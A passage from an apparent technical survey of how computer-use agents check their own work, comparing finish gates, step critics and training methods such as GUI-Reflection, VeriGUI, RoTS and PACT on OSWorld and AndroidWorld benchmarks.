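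The single agent in this comparison therefore also acts as its own critic. Lu and colleagues published a prompt for a variant that may not edit files directly. In it, they instruct the agent to look at a full-size screenshot if the result is visual, read exact values back, reopen saved files and reload web pages. The agent must repair any defect it finds and check again. In a reimbursement task, the agent found that the review page showed a date range running backwards, from 2 December to 21 November. It identified the cause as the application sorting the dates as text, and left the correct claim unchanged. A separate critic with only the final screenshot might well have rejected the claim.

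Two of the paired traces, both from GPT-5.6 Sol, show how the extra roles can help or hurt. Lu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so they don't indicate how often either outcome occurs. The helpers in these runs have different names from those in the main description. A "binder" extracts the requirements, a critic looks for defects, and a verifier must declare the result ready before the agent may submit it.

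The first task was to record seven dashboard pages in an animated GIF under one megabyte. The single agent assembled seven screenshots in 32 steps and scored 0.95 because the file had too few frames. In the multi-agent run, the critic objected that a few stills did not show the walkthrough and recommended a screen recording. The actor made one with 156 frames and scored 1.00 in 129 steps, so the critic's advice turned a failure into a success under strict scoring.

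In the second task, the agent had to edit six slides according to their speaker notes. The single agent finished in 42 steps with a perfect score. The multi-agent run used all 300 steps and never submitted, because the verifier returned "unknown" three times. Its slides scored 0.95. The only mistake was a gap of a quarter of an inch between two text boxes, where the benchmark required a little over an inch. The critic and the verifier used 82 of the 300 steps but missed it, and the critic's final review found no defect.

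CUAWright works mainly through the terminal, so its result is limited evidence about agents that click. It can move the mouse and take screenshots by command, but it usually observes text. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 30 of the 105 runs without any mouse or keyboard input, and some of the other 75 used such input only to bring a window to the front. An agent that can print the contents of a saved file has better evidence for checking its own work than one that sees only a screenshot, so a second agent adds less.

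The single agent's self-checks still leave many errors. GPT-5.6 Sol's most common failure was output that looked right but wasn't precise enough (19.0%). It also put the right content in the wrong place (10.5%) or left part of the task undone (7.6%). In principle, a careful reviewer could catch all three kinds.

### A gate that inspects the saved result

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026), a Salesforce system built around Claude Opus 4.8, is a counterexample. It also works mainly through code, and it hands a subgoal to a separate GUI agent only when no file or program interface is enough, which happened on 28 of OSWorld 2.0's 108 tasks.

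When the main agent reports that it has finished, the harness starts a separate "finish gate". The gate receives the user's request word for word and can run commands, read files and query web pages, but it has no editing tools. It does not receive the main agent's history, plan or reasons for stopping. It must check the result in the file or database named in the request, and it may not accept evidence from a side file that the agent created. If the gate rejects the result, the main agent receives a specific description of what is missing and tries to repair it, for up to three rounds.

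All of StateAct's agents used Claude Opus 4.8, so this is self-critique in a fresh context, with the actor's explanations removed. The gate therefore can't rely on the agent's claim that a step worked when it didn't. In one run, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. A copy in the Downloads folder contained all 14, but the gate found only eight in the calendar's own store and sent the agent back to work.

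| Version | Strict | Partial |
|---|---|---|
| Complete StateAct | 26.9% | 61.6% |
| Without the finish gate | 23.1% | 57.5% |
| Without the plan and context management | 21.3% | 58.7% |
| With mouse and keyboard tools in the main agent, no GUI agent | 18.5% | 51.3% |

On the strict score, the agent completed 29 tasks with the gate and 25 without it. Under McNemar's test, that difference would just reach significance if the gate turned four failures into successes and caused no new failures, but even one new failure would put it below the threshold. Another comparison by Yang and colleagues gives a sense of the noise. When they let the main agent delegate work more deeply, it used the option on only seven of the 108 tasks, yet the partial score fell from 61.6% to about 58%, about as much as when they removed the gate.

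The gate's own record is better evidence of its effect. It sent the agent back on 28 tasks, and six of these ended in success. Some of the six may already have been right when the gate rejected them, so it rescued at most six, which is consistent with the four-task gain in the ablation. The gate seems to have done little harm, which is plausible because it runs only at the end and can't change anything itself.

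The gate also missed most failures. Of 79 tasks with an imperfect result, 76 reached the gate, and its final verdict was a pass on 68 of those (89%). Yang and colleagues attribute only 14 of the imperfect results to faults that a check of the saved files should have caught, such as output in the wrong place. The largest group, 38 tasks, came from reasoning errors, where the agent computed a wrong value or misread the instruction. The gate derives the value again from the same sources with the same model and often makes the same mistake independently, so hiding the actor's explanations from it doesn't help in these cases.

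In one exception, a task with 40 customer records, the gate recomputed every status and found that one came from an outdated record. The agent located a newer email, corrected the status, and passed the second check. Recomputing can therefore catch a careless mistake in a value, though it rarely catches a misunderstanding.

### What differs between the two tests

Both tests use OSWorld 2.0 and agents that work mostly through code, but they change different things.

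| | CUAWright | StateAct |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | minimal agent, with and without helpers | complete system, with and without its gate |
| Model | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Extra roles | planner and verifier together | gate alone |
| Input to the check | record of the run, planner's criteria | user's request, read access to the machine |
| Budget | 300 steps for all roles | 200 turns for the main agent, up to three gate rounds |
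| Strict successes with and without the extra roles | 25 and 27; 26 and 29 | 29 and 25 |

The most important difference is probably where the criteria come from. CUAWright's verifier relies on criteria from a planner that often wrote bad ones, while StateAct's gate works from the request itself. CUAWright's experiment tests the planner and verifier together, so it can't show how a verifier would do alone. The planner may have cancelled out a small benefit from the verifier, and testing CUAWright with only a verifier would show whether it did.

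The budget also matters. On the slide task, CUAWright's helpers used 102 of the 300 steps, which the actor needed for its own work, and the verifier could delay submission indefinitely. StateAct limits its gate to three rounds of objections, which don't count against the main agent's budget. VLAA-GUI's completion check also lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score when the step limit was short.

The comparison also favours StateAct's gate because its developers tuned the whole system with the gate in place, while CUAWright's developers designed an agent to work alone and then added helpers. Claude Opus 4.8 may also check its own work less thoroughly than the two GPT models do, but neither experiment tests this.

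Both results are close to zero. They could easily have come out this way if a separate verifier added one or two points to such agents' scores. Of the three components, only Agent S2's planner changed the score by clearly more than chance when it was removed.

### Training a model to notice its mistakes

If strong models check themselves, they must have learned to do so in training. Ordinary training for GUI agents tends to weaken this tendency, because most of the examples are recordings of successful runs, which rarely include states where the last click was wrong.

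Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-Reflection*, tested how well models recognise failed actions. They showed models two consecutive screenshots and a description of what the action between them should have achieved, and asked whether it had succeeded. InternVL2.5-8B, a general vision-language model, recognised 51% of the failed actions and 74% of the successful ones. After ordinary GUI pre-training, the same model recognised 22% of the failures and 94% of the successes. It had become better at operating screens but more likely to judge any action successful. Among larger general models, GPT-4o recognised 93% of the failures and Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognised 57%.

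ByteDance's UI-TARS screen-control models were an early attempt to train reflection directly. The version released in January 2025 practised online and learned to correct itself from human annotators' feedback. Wu and colleagues object that this needs human labour and comes only in the last stage of training, after earlier stages have already weakened the model's ability to correct itself.

GUI-Reflection adds automatically generated training data about mistakes at all three training stages. During pre-training, the model learns to judge whether an action worked, to choose the action that undoes it, and to try again after learning that its first click missed. After this training, the 8-billion-parameter model recognised 94% of failed actions, about as many as GPT-4o. When told that its click had missed and given two more tries, it located the right element 89.6% of the time, compared with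 87.4% when it made three independent guesses and any correct one counted as a success. For the model with ordinary GUI training, three independent guesses did better than the informed retries.

The second stage uses recorded runs. Because these runs contain few errors, a language model rewrites the user's goal so that a correct action becomes a plausible mistake, then writes a next step in which the agent recognises the mistake and recovers. In other examples, the pipeline inserts a useless click, such as one on a plain label, before the right action.

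In the third stage the model practises on an emulated phone. When a run fails, the training pipeline finds the first wrong step and keeps everything before it. It then creates two training examples, one showing the action the model should have taken and one showing how it should have responded to the wrong one. For instance, if the agent taps an alarm's time instead of its switch, a settings dialog opens. The second example teaches it to state the mistake, press Cancel and return to the list.

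Wu and colleagues tested these additions on the harder tasks in their own phone environment. A model trained only on successful runs completed 14.6% of the tasks. Reflection examples in the second stage raised this to 23.6%, and the online lessons about mistakes raised it to 34.7%. The last gain can't all be credited to better self-correction, because half of those lessons teach the right action in the first place. On AndroidWorld, the final model scored 34.5%, close to the 33.0% scored by the 7-billion-parameter version of UI-TARS.

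VeriGUI, from Baidu, checks its own work at every step. In *Don't Act Blindly*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026) train the model to end each step by predicting how the screen should change. At the next step, it compares the new screen with that prediction and reports either success or no change before it acts again. The model therefore critiques its last action in the same context and the same response in which it chooses the next one.

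The training signal rests on an assumption about failures, namely that a failed action usually leaves the screen as it was. Zhang and colleagues can then create failures without running a phone, by pairing the old screenshot with a history that claims the action took place. The correct report is "no change", and the pipeline knows this without any judge. After a supervised stage in which 30% of the examples are such failures, reinforcement learning rewards the model with

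R = R_act + 0.5 R_eff + 0.5 R_ver

Here R_act scores the action, R_eff scores the predicted effect by its similarity to a reference description, and R_ver scores the report on the previous action. R_ver is 1 for a correct report, −0.5 for reporting no change after an action that worked, and −2 for reporting success after an action that failed.

The uneven penalties change how sure the model should be before it reports success. If q is the probability that the last action worked, the expected reward is q − 2(1 − q) = 3q − 2 for reporting success and (1 − q) − 0.5q = 1 − 1.5q for reporting no change. Reporting success is therefore better only if q is above 2/3, whereas the threshold would be 1/2 with equal penalties. The higher threshold leads to more false alarms but fewer missed failures, which is sensible if a false alarm only causes one repeated tap.

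Zhang and colleagues measured each stage with a 3-billion-parameter model on AndroidControl, a set of recorded phone tasks. They injected failures and counted how often the model recovered with a correct action.

| Training | Recovery after an injected failure | Simulated task success |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-VL-3B) | 35.0% | 0% |
| Successful runs only | 29.7% | 10.0% |
| With synthetic failures | 45.5% | 13.3% |
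| With reinforcement learning | 51.1% | 16.7% |

Ordinary training again made the model better at tasks and worse at recovering. In the last stage, rewarding only the action gave 44.9% recovery. Adding the reward for honest reports raised it to 48.1%, and the reward for predictions accounts for the rest of the increase. On live AndroidWorld tasks, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 25.1%, against 14.9% for the untrained model and 22.7% for the best open model tested. The trained model produced about 45% more text per step than the untrained one.

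The assumption about failures also limits the method. The method can report only "success" or "no change", but a click on the wrong menu changes the screen without succeeding. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't cover accidental navigation, half-loaded pages or crashes, and that performance falls as tasks get longer.

### Practice on the agent's own errors

Many real mistakes become visible only several steps later. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed failed OSWorld runs from 12 agents. They found that planning mistakes and misjudged progress were much harder to recover from than misplaced clicks, and rarer in existing training data. They also built a test with 1,216 cases in which an agent takes over a run after a mistake it did not make, receives the misleading history, and has to finish the task.

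Recovery gets harder as more steps follow the mistake. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 46.1% of the tasks when it took over one step after the error and 33.5% when it took over five steps after. Noticing the error wasn't enough to recover from it. GPT-5.1 alone and GPT-5.1 with a separate model for locating screen elements noticed the error equally often, in about 34% of cases. When they took over one step after the error, the pair completed 44.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.1 alone completed 16.5%. Dividing the work helped here because the second model was better at locating screen elements, which GPT-5.1 did badly. Using a second copy of GPT-5.1 as critic wouldn't have added that skill.

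Bu and colleagues developed a method called RoTS to train GUI agents to recover from mistakes. For each of 20,000 tasks, it builds a tree of attempts, starting with four independent runs. It restarts successful runs from the steps where the model is most likely to go wrong, which uncovers new kinds of failure. It restarts failed runs from the point of error, with written advice drawn from neighbouring attempts. This produces long examples of recovery from mistakes that GUI agents actually make. Bu and colleagues then fine-tune Qwen2.5-VL on the data with plain supervised learning.

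The experiment compared sources of recovery examples, using 100,000 training samples each time, of which up to 10,000 could be about recovery. All four models are the 7-billion-parameter version, and they are scored by their success on OSWorld.

| Ordinary steps | Recovery steps | Success |
|---|---|---|
| human recordings | none | 15.3% |
| human recordings | from human mistakes | 16.1% |
| human recordings | from agents' own mistakes | 18.8% |
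| RoTS | from agents' own mistakes | 21.4% |

Replacing human mistakes with the agents' own raised success by 2.7 points, so the source of the errors matters more than the presence of recovery steps. Success peaked when a tenth of the data concerned recovery and fell to 14.8% at three tenths, lower than with no recovery data. Even the final models sometimes used up steps on needless reflection. Too much training in self-correction makes a model interrupt itself, much as a critic that raises too many false alarms interrupts its agent.

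With 800,000 training samples, the 32-billion-parameter version averaged 47.4% on OSWorld and solved 33.8% of the tasks in all four of its runs. OpenCUA-32B, a comparable open model, scored 34.1% and 15.5% on the same measures. The share of tasks solved in every run was thus 71% of the average success rate for the trained model, compared with 45% for OpenCUA. Better recovery would be expected to produce this kind of gain, but the training data also taught ordinary skills.

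### Keeping a correct plan when the action is wrong

Some failures happen because an agent's action doesn't match its stated intention, so fixing them requires neither a better plan nor a better judgement of the result. For example, an agent may write that it will tap the "+" button on the screen and then issue a command to launch the app. A critic that checks actions before they run could catch the mismatch at run time, while PACT, a method from Ant Group and Tsinghua University, uses it during training.

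*PACT* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) starts from reinforcement learning with group advantages, the kind of signal CODA uses. The model writes eight responses to the same screen, each with reasoning and an action. In the usual method, a response's advantage applies to every word in it, so when a correct plan is followed by a wrong click, the negative advantage makes both less likely.

PACT uses the recorded correct action to find responses in which the plan was right but the action failed to carry it out. In those responses, it removes the penalty on the words of the plan by replacing their advantage A with max(A, 0), and leaves everything else unchanged. It then attaches the correct action to the model's own reasoning and trains the model to prefer that ending over the one it wrote. PACT applies neither correction when the plan was wrong, because the agent would only learn to carry out a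 bad plan.

| Training, same starting model on each platform | AndroidWorld | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the action only | 60.3% | 40.9% |
| + repair of any wrong action | 61.2% | 41.2% |
| + repair only where the plan was right | 62.9% | 42.6% |
| + protection of the plan (PACT) | 69.0% | 44.2% |

The gains are 10 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks and 12 of OSWorld's 369, with no extra model calls at run time. The OSWorld gain is less certain because Qwen3.5-9B, the base model of the phone version, has a published OSWorld score of 41.8%, higher than the reward-only baseline's 40.9%, although the settings differ.

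Training a model to fix its errors can also break actions it previously got right. On recorded phone screens with only the overall goal given, training aimed at repairing every wrong action corrected 669 of the baseline's errors but broke 638 correct actions. PACT corrected 631 and broke 553. When the instructions also spelled out each step, PACT broke 26 more actions than it corrected, so it doesn't improve every kind of decision. Cai and colleagues argue that protecting what the model already does well matters most on long tasks, where each action changes the screen for the next.

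### When the judge in training makes mistakes

All these methods need something to decide which actions or runs were good, and a language model in that role will sometimes be wrong. Random errors do less damage in reinforcement learning than one might expect. Suppose the judge approves a share t of successful runs and a share w of failed ones, and approval earns a reward of 1. A way of acting that succeeds with probability q then earns on average

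w + (t − w)q

Subtracting the group's mean reward removes the constant w, so better behaviour still earns more as long as t is larger than w. The gap t − w sets the strength of the signal. A judge that is right 90% of the time on both successes and failures has a gap of 0.8. In its final verdicts, StateAct's finish gate passed 28 of 29 successes and 68 of 76 imperfect results, a gap of 0.07. With such a judge, the difference in reward between good and bad behaviour would be very small relative to the noise. The gate's first verdicts may have separated successes from imperfect results better, since the final ones come after repairs.

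The formula assumes that the judge's errors don't depend on how the agent acts. If a judge works from screenshots and approves every document that looks right, an agent that never saves gets the same reward as one that does, so training won't teach it to save.

Supervised methods have a different problem, since they train the agent to copy whatever the judge approves. Bu and colleagues' judge of whole runs agreed with people 90% of the time. Two of the three agents that produced their data succeed on about 28% of OSWorld tasks. At that rate, a judge that was wrong on 10% of successes and 10% of failures would approve 25% of all runs correctly and 7% wrongly, so more than a fifth of the approved runs would be failures. CODA reduced the same problem with repeated votes.

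RoTS selects single steps for training instead of whole runs. One model checks whether a step fits the plan, another checks whether the agent executed it correctly, and the pipeline drops steps that fail. A wrongly approved run can still contribute its good steps, and a failed run can contribute the steps before its mistake. The earlier actions in a run serve only as context, so the model doesn't learn to imitate them.

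GUI-Reflection checks many task outcomes with a program that reads the phone's settings and databases. A language model judges the cases that code can't reach, using written guidance for each kind of task. PACT's rules compare plans and actions with a recorded answer. If a plan is too vague to check, the response keeps its ordinary reward and PACT makes no correction, so a gap in the rules may leave an error uncorrected but doesn't introduce a wrong correction. But a correct action that differs from the recorded one still counts as an error, and Cai and colleagues suggest training with several reference answers to reduce this.

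## Adding a critic before each action

Most users of a commercial model can't retrain it to notice its own mistakes, but they can add a critic that reviews each action before the agent takes it. The critic receives the user's request, the earlier actions, the current screenshot and the proposed action. If the critic rejects the action, the agent tries again, with or without the critic's advice. In some versions, the agent proposes several candidate actions and the critic picks the best.

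### Stopping a mistake before it happens

Checking an action before it runs can prevent damage that a later check could only detect. *Look Before You Leap* (Wanyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which the user wanted to rename an audio recording and the agent proposed tapping the delete button. The paper's critic, GUI-Critic-R1, rejected the tap. In another run, the agent had already recorded the single video the user asked for and was about to press record again, and the critic advised it to stop. Rejecting a bad action also saves the steps needed to undo it.

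But a critic that judges an action beforehand can't detect when a correct tap has no effect. Zhang and colleagues, who developed VeriGUI, list network latency, rendering delays and system interruptions as causes of such failures. Unless the system compares the screens from before and after the tap, the history will record the tap as done.

The critic also needs knowledge of how the application works. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* examined 65 wrong judgments by a critic that scores individual steps of recorded desktop runs.

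The 2026 paper traces 27 of them to missing knowledge of the application. For example, the critic treated the password manager as the place to change cookie settings, and it expected "!" in a spreadsheet reference where LibreOffice Calc uses a full stop. In another 15, the critic misread the screen, and in 12 it ignored a requirement stated in the request, such as "on sale". An actor of similar size probably lacks the same knowledge, so the critic may approve its mistakes.

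### Where the wrong examples come from

Recorded demonstrations contain almost nothing but correct actions, so a critic's developers have to find or make wrong ones. Four teams did this in different ways:

- Wanyan and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model propose actions on recorded phone screens and kept the ones that didn't match the recording.
- Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *OS-Oracle*, spoiled correct actions by rule. They inserted typing before the click that selects the field, repeated a click, ended a task early or moved a click to another element.
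- Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *GAIA* (unrelated to the question-answering benchmark of that name), collected real proposals from two UI-TARS models.
- Lee, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, had a language model alter correct actions according to a list of 12 error types.

| Critic | Training examples | Platforms | What the critic returns |
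|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 11,000 | phone | score, reasoning and a suggested action |
| OS-Oracle | 310,000 | phone, web, desktop | reasoning, then yes or no |
| GAIA's critic | 270,000, later 352,000 | phone | "correct" or "wrong", with a probability |
| HiViG (Lee and colleagues) | 52,000 | phone, web, desktop | verdict, error type and explanation |

All four critics are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A critic's accuracy depends heavily on the source of the wrong examples it is trained on. When Wanyan and colleagues replaced their realistic errors with random actions, their critic's accuracy on phone tasks fell from 69.2% to 50.5%, no better than guessing. Wu and colleagues' critic did slightly worse than the untrained model when trained on wrong actions picked out by GPT-4o (55.4% against 58.3%), but reached 60.0% with the same number of rule-made errors.

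The explanations also need care, because an annotating model that already has the right verdict can write a plausible argument for it without examining the screen. Wanyan and colleagues therefore withheld the verdict and kept only the reasoning that reached it independently. Lee and colleagues showed their annotator the screen that actually followed each correct action, so that the explanation described a real effect. When the annotator did not see that screen, the agent guided by the resulting critic completed 20.8% of web tasks, down from 25.3%.

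Lee and colleagues also tried to keep their critic from relying on the actor's description of its own action. In one run, the actor wrote that it would click the "Sales" menu, but its coordinates pointed to the "Catalog" icon beside it. GUI-Critic-R1 approved the click. HiViG draws a red X on the screenshot at the proposed coordinates, and its critic must first name what is under the X. For this check, 30% of the training examples omit the actor's description, so the critic has to use the image.

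Wang and colleagues instead trained their critic to answer with a single word, without reasoning first. They rank eight proposed actions by the probability the critic gives to the word "correct". This critic judged 83.2% of actions correctly, compared with 70.8% for one that reasoned first. They conclude that quick judgement works better, but the reasoning critic had only 30,000 training examples and a different training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

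### Accuracy on single actions

The highest accuracies come from tests that resemble the training data. GAIA's 83.2% was measured on the same two phone datasets that supplied its training examples, with the recorded action as the answer key. A click counts as correct if it lands within 14% of the screen distance from the recorded one, but a valid alternative action can count as wrong, as in one case where the agent used the phone's Back function and the recording had a tap on a Back icon.

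GUI-Critic-R1 also depends on familiar material. It scored 69.2% on new instructions for phone apps, 14 points more than the model it started from. On unfamiliar apps it scored 58.8%, a gain of under two points, and on websites 63.1%, a gain of four. GPT-4o scored higher on both unfamiliar apps and websites.

Wu and colleagues built OS-Critic Bench, which can be used to compare critics. People labelled 738 actions proposed by Qwen2.5-VL-7B as helpful or unhelpful for the task. The accuracies in the table come from Wu and colleagues and from Lee and colleagues. The last two columns are calculated from each critic's accuracy and F1 score. F1 combines the share of correct actions that the critic accepts with the share of accepted actions that are correct. The calculation assumes that 52% of the proposals are correct, as Lee and colleagues' figures imply. Assuming an even split would change the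 results by about three points at most.

| Critic | Accuracy | Wrong actions rejected | Correct actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.2% | 71% | 35% |
| OS-Oracle | 68.0% | 52% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 62.2% | 48% | 25% |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 59.5% | 31% | 14% |
| HiViG | 59.3% | 18% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 58.3% | 36% | 21% |

OS-Oracle has an advantage here because the test draws partly on the same sources as its training data. HiViG is barely more accurate than an untrained model, but it makes different errors, approving most wrong actions and almost never blocking a correct one.

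That difference matters more in use than on the test, because about half of the test proposals are wrong, while a working agent's proposals are mostly right. If 90 of 100 proposals are right, OS-Oracle would reject about five wrong ones and 15 correct ones, while HiViG would reject about two of each. Counting both rescued and spoiled tasks, HiViG could therefore do less harm despite its lower accuracy.

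### From better steps to finished tasks

Wanyan and colleagues tested GUI-Critic-R1 on AndroidWorld, where the agent completed 22.4% of the 116 tasks alone and 27.6% with the critic, a net gain of six tasks. This gain is significant under McNemar's test only if the agent failed no more than one task with the critic that it had completed alone. Among tasks that had the same outcome either way, the agent took fewer steps with the critic on 32% of them.

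Untrained critics in the same position gave little or no benefit. GPT-4o left success unchanged at 22.4%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered it to 20.3%, and the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL raised it to 23.2%. When GPT-4o judged each action after execution instead, success rose to 25.0%. Wanyan and colleagues explain that GPT-4o is poor at predicting what an action will do, and a critic that can see the resulting screen doesn't need to predict it.

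When the critic rejects a proposed action, OS-Oracle's harness prompts the agent for a new one, up to three times, before the run continues. *OS-Oracle* reports results for two agents and three critics.

| Agent | Benchmark | No critic | OS-Oracle | GUI-Critic-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | OSWorld | 29.2% | 31.0% | 24.2% | 28.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | AndroidWorld | 31.6% | 33.6% | 31.0% | 30.2% |
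| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | OSWorld | 5.0% | 11.6% | 5.8% | 4.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | AndroidWorld | 22.4% | 31.9% | 29.4% | 24.0% |

Training raised OS-Oracle's step accuracy by almost ten points, but adding it to UI-TARS raised task success on OSWorld by 1.8 points. That is six or seven tasks, which could be chance. GUI-Critic-R1, which was trained only on phone screens, lowered UI-TARS's success rate by five points on the same desktop benchmark.

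Wu and colleagues attribute the small gain mainly to UI-TARS, which they say follows instructions poorly and so makes little use of the critic's feedback. With the critic, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general model, gained 6.6 points on OSWorld and 9.5 on AndroidWorld. Qwen also failed more tasks on its own, which left more room for improvement, but this doesn't explain the whole difference. On AndroidWorld, Qwen's net gain equals 12% of the tasks it failed alone, compared with only 3% for UI-TARS.

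The explanation is therefore plausible, though the two agents also differ in size and training. Counting how often UI-TARS changed its proposal after a rejection, and how often the new proposal was better, would test the explanation more directly.

GAIA's critic produced some of the largest gains, but they were in single-step accuracy. With its help, UI-TARS 1.5 matched the recorded action in 47.8% of steps on one phone dataset, up from 32.9%. A second round of training raised this to 50.2%. Wang and colleagues call this the success rate, but the agent never has to continue from the screen its own action produced, so the result doesn't show how many more tasks it would finish.

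### Judging the next action or remembering the last one

HiViG raises task completion much more than OS-Oracle does with UI-TARS, although HiViG's critic is less accurate on single steps. This critic runs twice per step. Before the agent proposes an action, the critic compares the last two screens and updates a short summary of what the agent has achieved. After the proposal, it checks the action with the red X in place, and the agent may revise a rejected action once.

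Lee and colleagues tested it on websites (WebArenaLitev2, 154 tasks), phones (AndroidLab, 138) and Windows (WindowsAgentArena, in a version with 145 tasks).

| Agent | Benchmark | No critic | GUI-Critic-R1 | HiViG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | WebArenaLitev2 | 13.0% | 13.6% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | AndroidLab | 44.2% | 49.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | WindowsAgentArena | 35.7% | 34.4% | 38.0% |
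| Gemini 3 Flash | WebArenaLitev2 | 30.5% | 22.1% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | AndroidLab | 58.0% | 53.6% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | WindowsAgentArena | 35.8% | 32.5% | 44.2% |

GUI-Critic-R1 lowered Gemini 3 Flash's success rate on all three benchmarks, with a drop of 8.4 points on the web tasks, while HiViG raised it on all three. But HiViG combines a summary with a check of the proposed action, and an ablation on WebArenaLitev2 suggests that the summary contributes more.

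| Parts in use | Qwen3-VL-32B | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13.5% | 30.0% |
| Check of the proposed action | 21.4% | 35.1% |
| Summary of progress | 23.4% | 42.9% |
| Both | 25.3% | 45.5% |

On its own, the check gained 7.9 points for one agent and 5.1 for the other. With the summary already in place, it added 1.9 and 2.6 points, or three and four tasks. The summary works more like a memory combined with a check of the previous action, and it doesn't evaluate the next one. It keeps the agent from repeating a click that did nothing, which matters especially on this benchmark because it allows only 15 steps.

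The critic and the summary both get fine visual details wrong. The critic accepted "dark red" when the user had asked for a red circle. In another run, an alarm's settings panel closed, and the summary wrongly recorded that the agent had deleted the alarm. Such an error affects every later step that relies on the summary. The extra calls also raised the average time per step from 8.2 to 17.4 seconds.

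### Gathering evidence before scoring

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-PRA*, examined why an ordinary step-scoring critic often fails to help. In their tests, the agent made eight proposals and the critic scored each from the screenshot alone. In a sample of 50 runs with unreliable scores, the critic had no suitable rule for what to check in 46% and couldn't make out the relevant detail in 34%, with some runs in both groups. A typical error was to reward a form that looked complete when the agent hadn't pressed "Save".

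GUI-PRA first retrieves general rules about interfaces that a stronger model extracted from successful and failed runs. It turns these rules into questions about the current screen, such as whether the agent has filled in every required field. The critic then gathers evidence with tools that list the elements on the screen, locate a named element or enlarge a region, before scoring the proposed actions.

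| Agent | Benchmark | No critic | Ordinary scoring | GUI-PRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | AndroidWorld | 20.3% | 19.8% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | AndroidWorld | 47.6% | 49.6% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Mobile-MiniWoB++ | 51.1% | 45.7% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Mobile-MiniWoB++ | 59.8% | 59.8% | 65.2% |

In all four rows the same model proposes the actions and scores them, so this is self-critique. Ordinary scoring lowered Qwen2.5-VL's result on AndroidWorld by 0.4 points, which is half a task, or effectively no change. On Mobile-MiniWoB++, a set of small single-page tasks, the model completed about five fewer tasks.

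More computation doesn't explain GUI-PRA's advantage. When the ordinary critic scored each proposal three times and averaged the results, Qwen3-VL-8B completed 48.3% of AndroidWorld tasks. GUI-PRA reached 50.0% without its tools and 51.7% without its rules. Giving the rules and tools to the actor instead of the critic reduced success from 47.6% to 32.8%, so separating the roles helped in this case.

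Step accuracy again predicted task success poorly, but this time a small gain in accuracy came with a larger gain in task success. On the phone part of OS-Critic Bench, GUI-PRA was only 0.7 points more accurate than ordinary scoring with Qwen2.5-VL, and 1.1 points with Qwen3-VL. On AndroidWorld, its gains in task success over ordinary scoring were about five points.

The critic can choose only from the actions the agent proposes. GUI-PRA gained mostly on easy tasks and almost nothing on hard ones, where Qwen3-VL-8B rarely completed a task even once in eight full attempts. The tools can also fail without warning. In one run, the tool for locating elements repeatedly mistook the Google Lens shortcut for the camera, and the agent moved back and forth between Lens and the home screen until it failed.

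### Few runs and modest agents

Lee and colleagues ran their main experiments once because of the cost. They checked only Qwen3-VL-32B with three runs per setting. That check confirmed the gains on the web (12.6% to 25.5%) and on phones (44.4% to 51.9%), with standard deviations of 1.2 points or less. The gain on Windows was 1.6 points. Gemini 3 Flash gained more on Windows, but that result comes from a single run. Xiong and colleagues' AndroidWorld scores often work out to a whole number of tasks plus a half, which suggests they are averages of two runs.

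The agents were also modest by current standards. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completes 29% of OSWorld tasks, and the strongest actors in these experiments, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B, are weaker than Claude Fable 5.

These critics may help such an agent less. They learned from the errors of small models, such as typing before selecting a field, whereas strong agents on long workflows rarely fail at clicking and more often overlook a requirement. False alarms also accumulate over many steps, even at a low rate. If HiViG rejects 1.9% of correct actions, independently of one another, it interrupts 44% of successful 30-action runs at least once. A small critic can still help a larger agent a little. GUI-PRA with an 8-billion-parameter critic raised Qwen3-VL-32B from 55.6% to 57.8% on AndroidWorld, a gain of two or three tasks.

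A critic that runs only before irreversible actions would have far fewer chances to interfere. Canale and Soulis tested supervisors that ran at these points in simulated shop work, and they spoiled almost no successful runs, though the test did not involve a screen. In the GUI experiments, the critic also checks ordinary clicks, and a deleted recording counts the same as any other failed task. The success rates therefore don't measure how much irreversible damage a critic prevents, and preventing that damage is the main reason for placing one before the action.

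## Critique of whole attempts: retrying and choosing the best

A critic that runs only after the agent has finished can't prevent a bad click, but it can use the whole run as evidence and can't interrupt one that was going well. It can write feedback for another attempt or choose the best of several. Either way, the agent does the task more than once, so a fair comparison gives an agent without a critic the same number of attempts.

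### Feedback for another attempt

*Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (Kim, Baldi and McAleer, 2023) reports an early and often cited result on self-critique for computer tasks. The method prompts a model to find problems in its own output and then write an improved version. On MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks, the model criticised its plan once, then adjusted each action to fit the page and the required command format. It made these revisions before the action ran, so the experiments don't test retries of a finished attempt.

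The same paper tested the prompt on eight sets of reasoning questions, where the model revised complete answers. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 78.0% to 85.4%. However, the loop stopped as soon as the answer matched the correct one, a practice that Huang and colleagues later criticised. Without this check against the correct answer, the method equalled plain prompting on half of the sets and did worse on the others.

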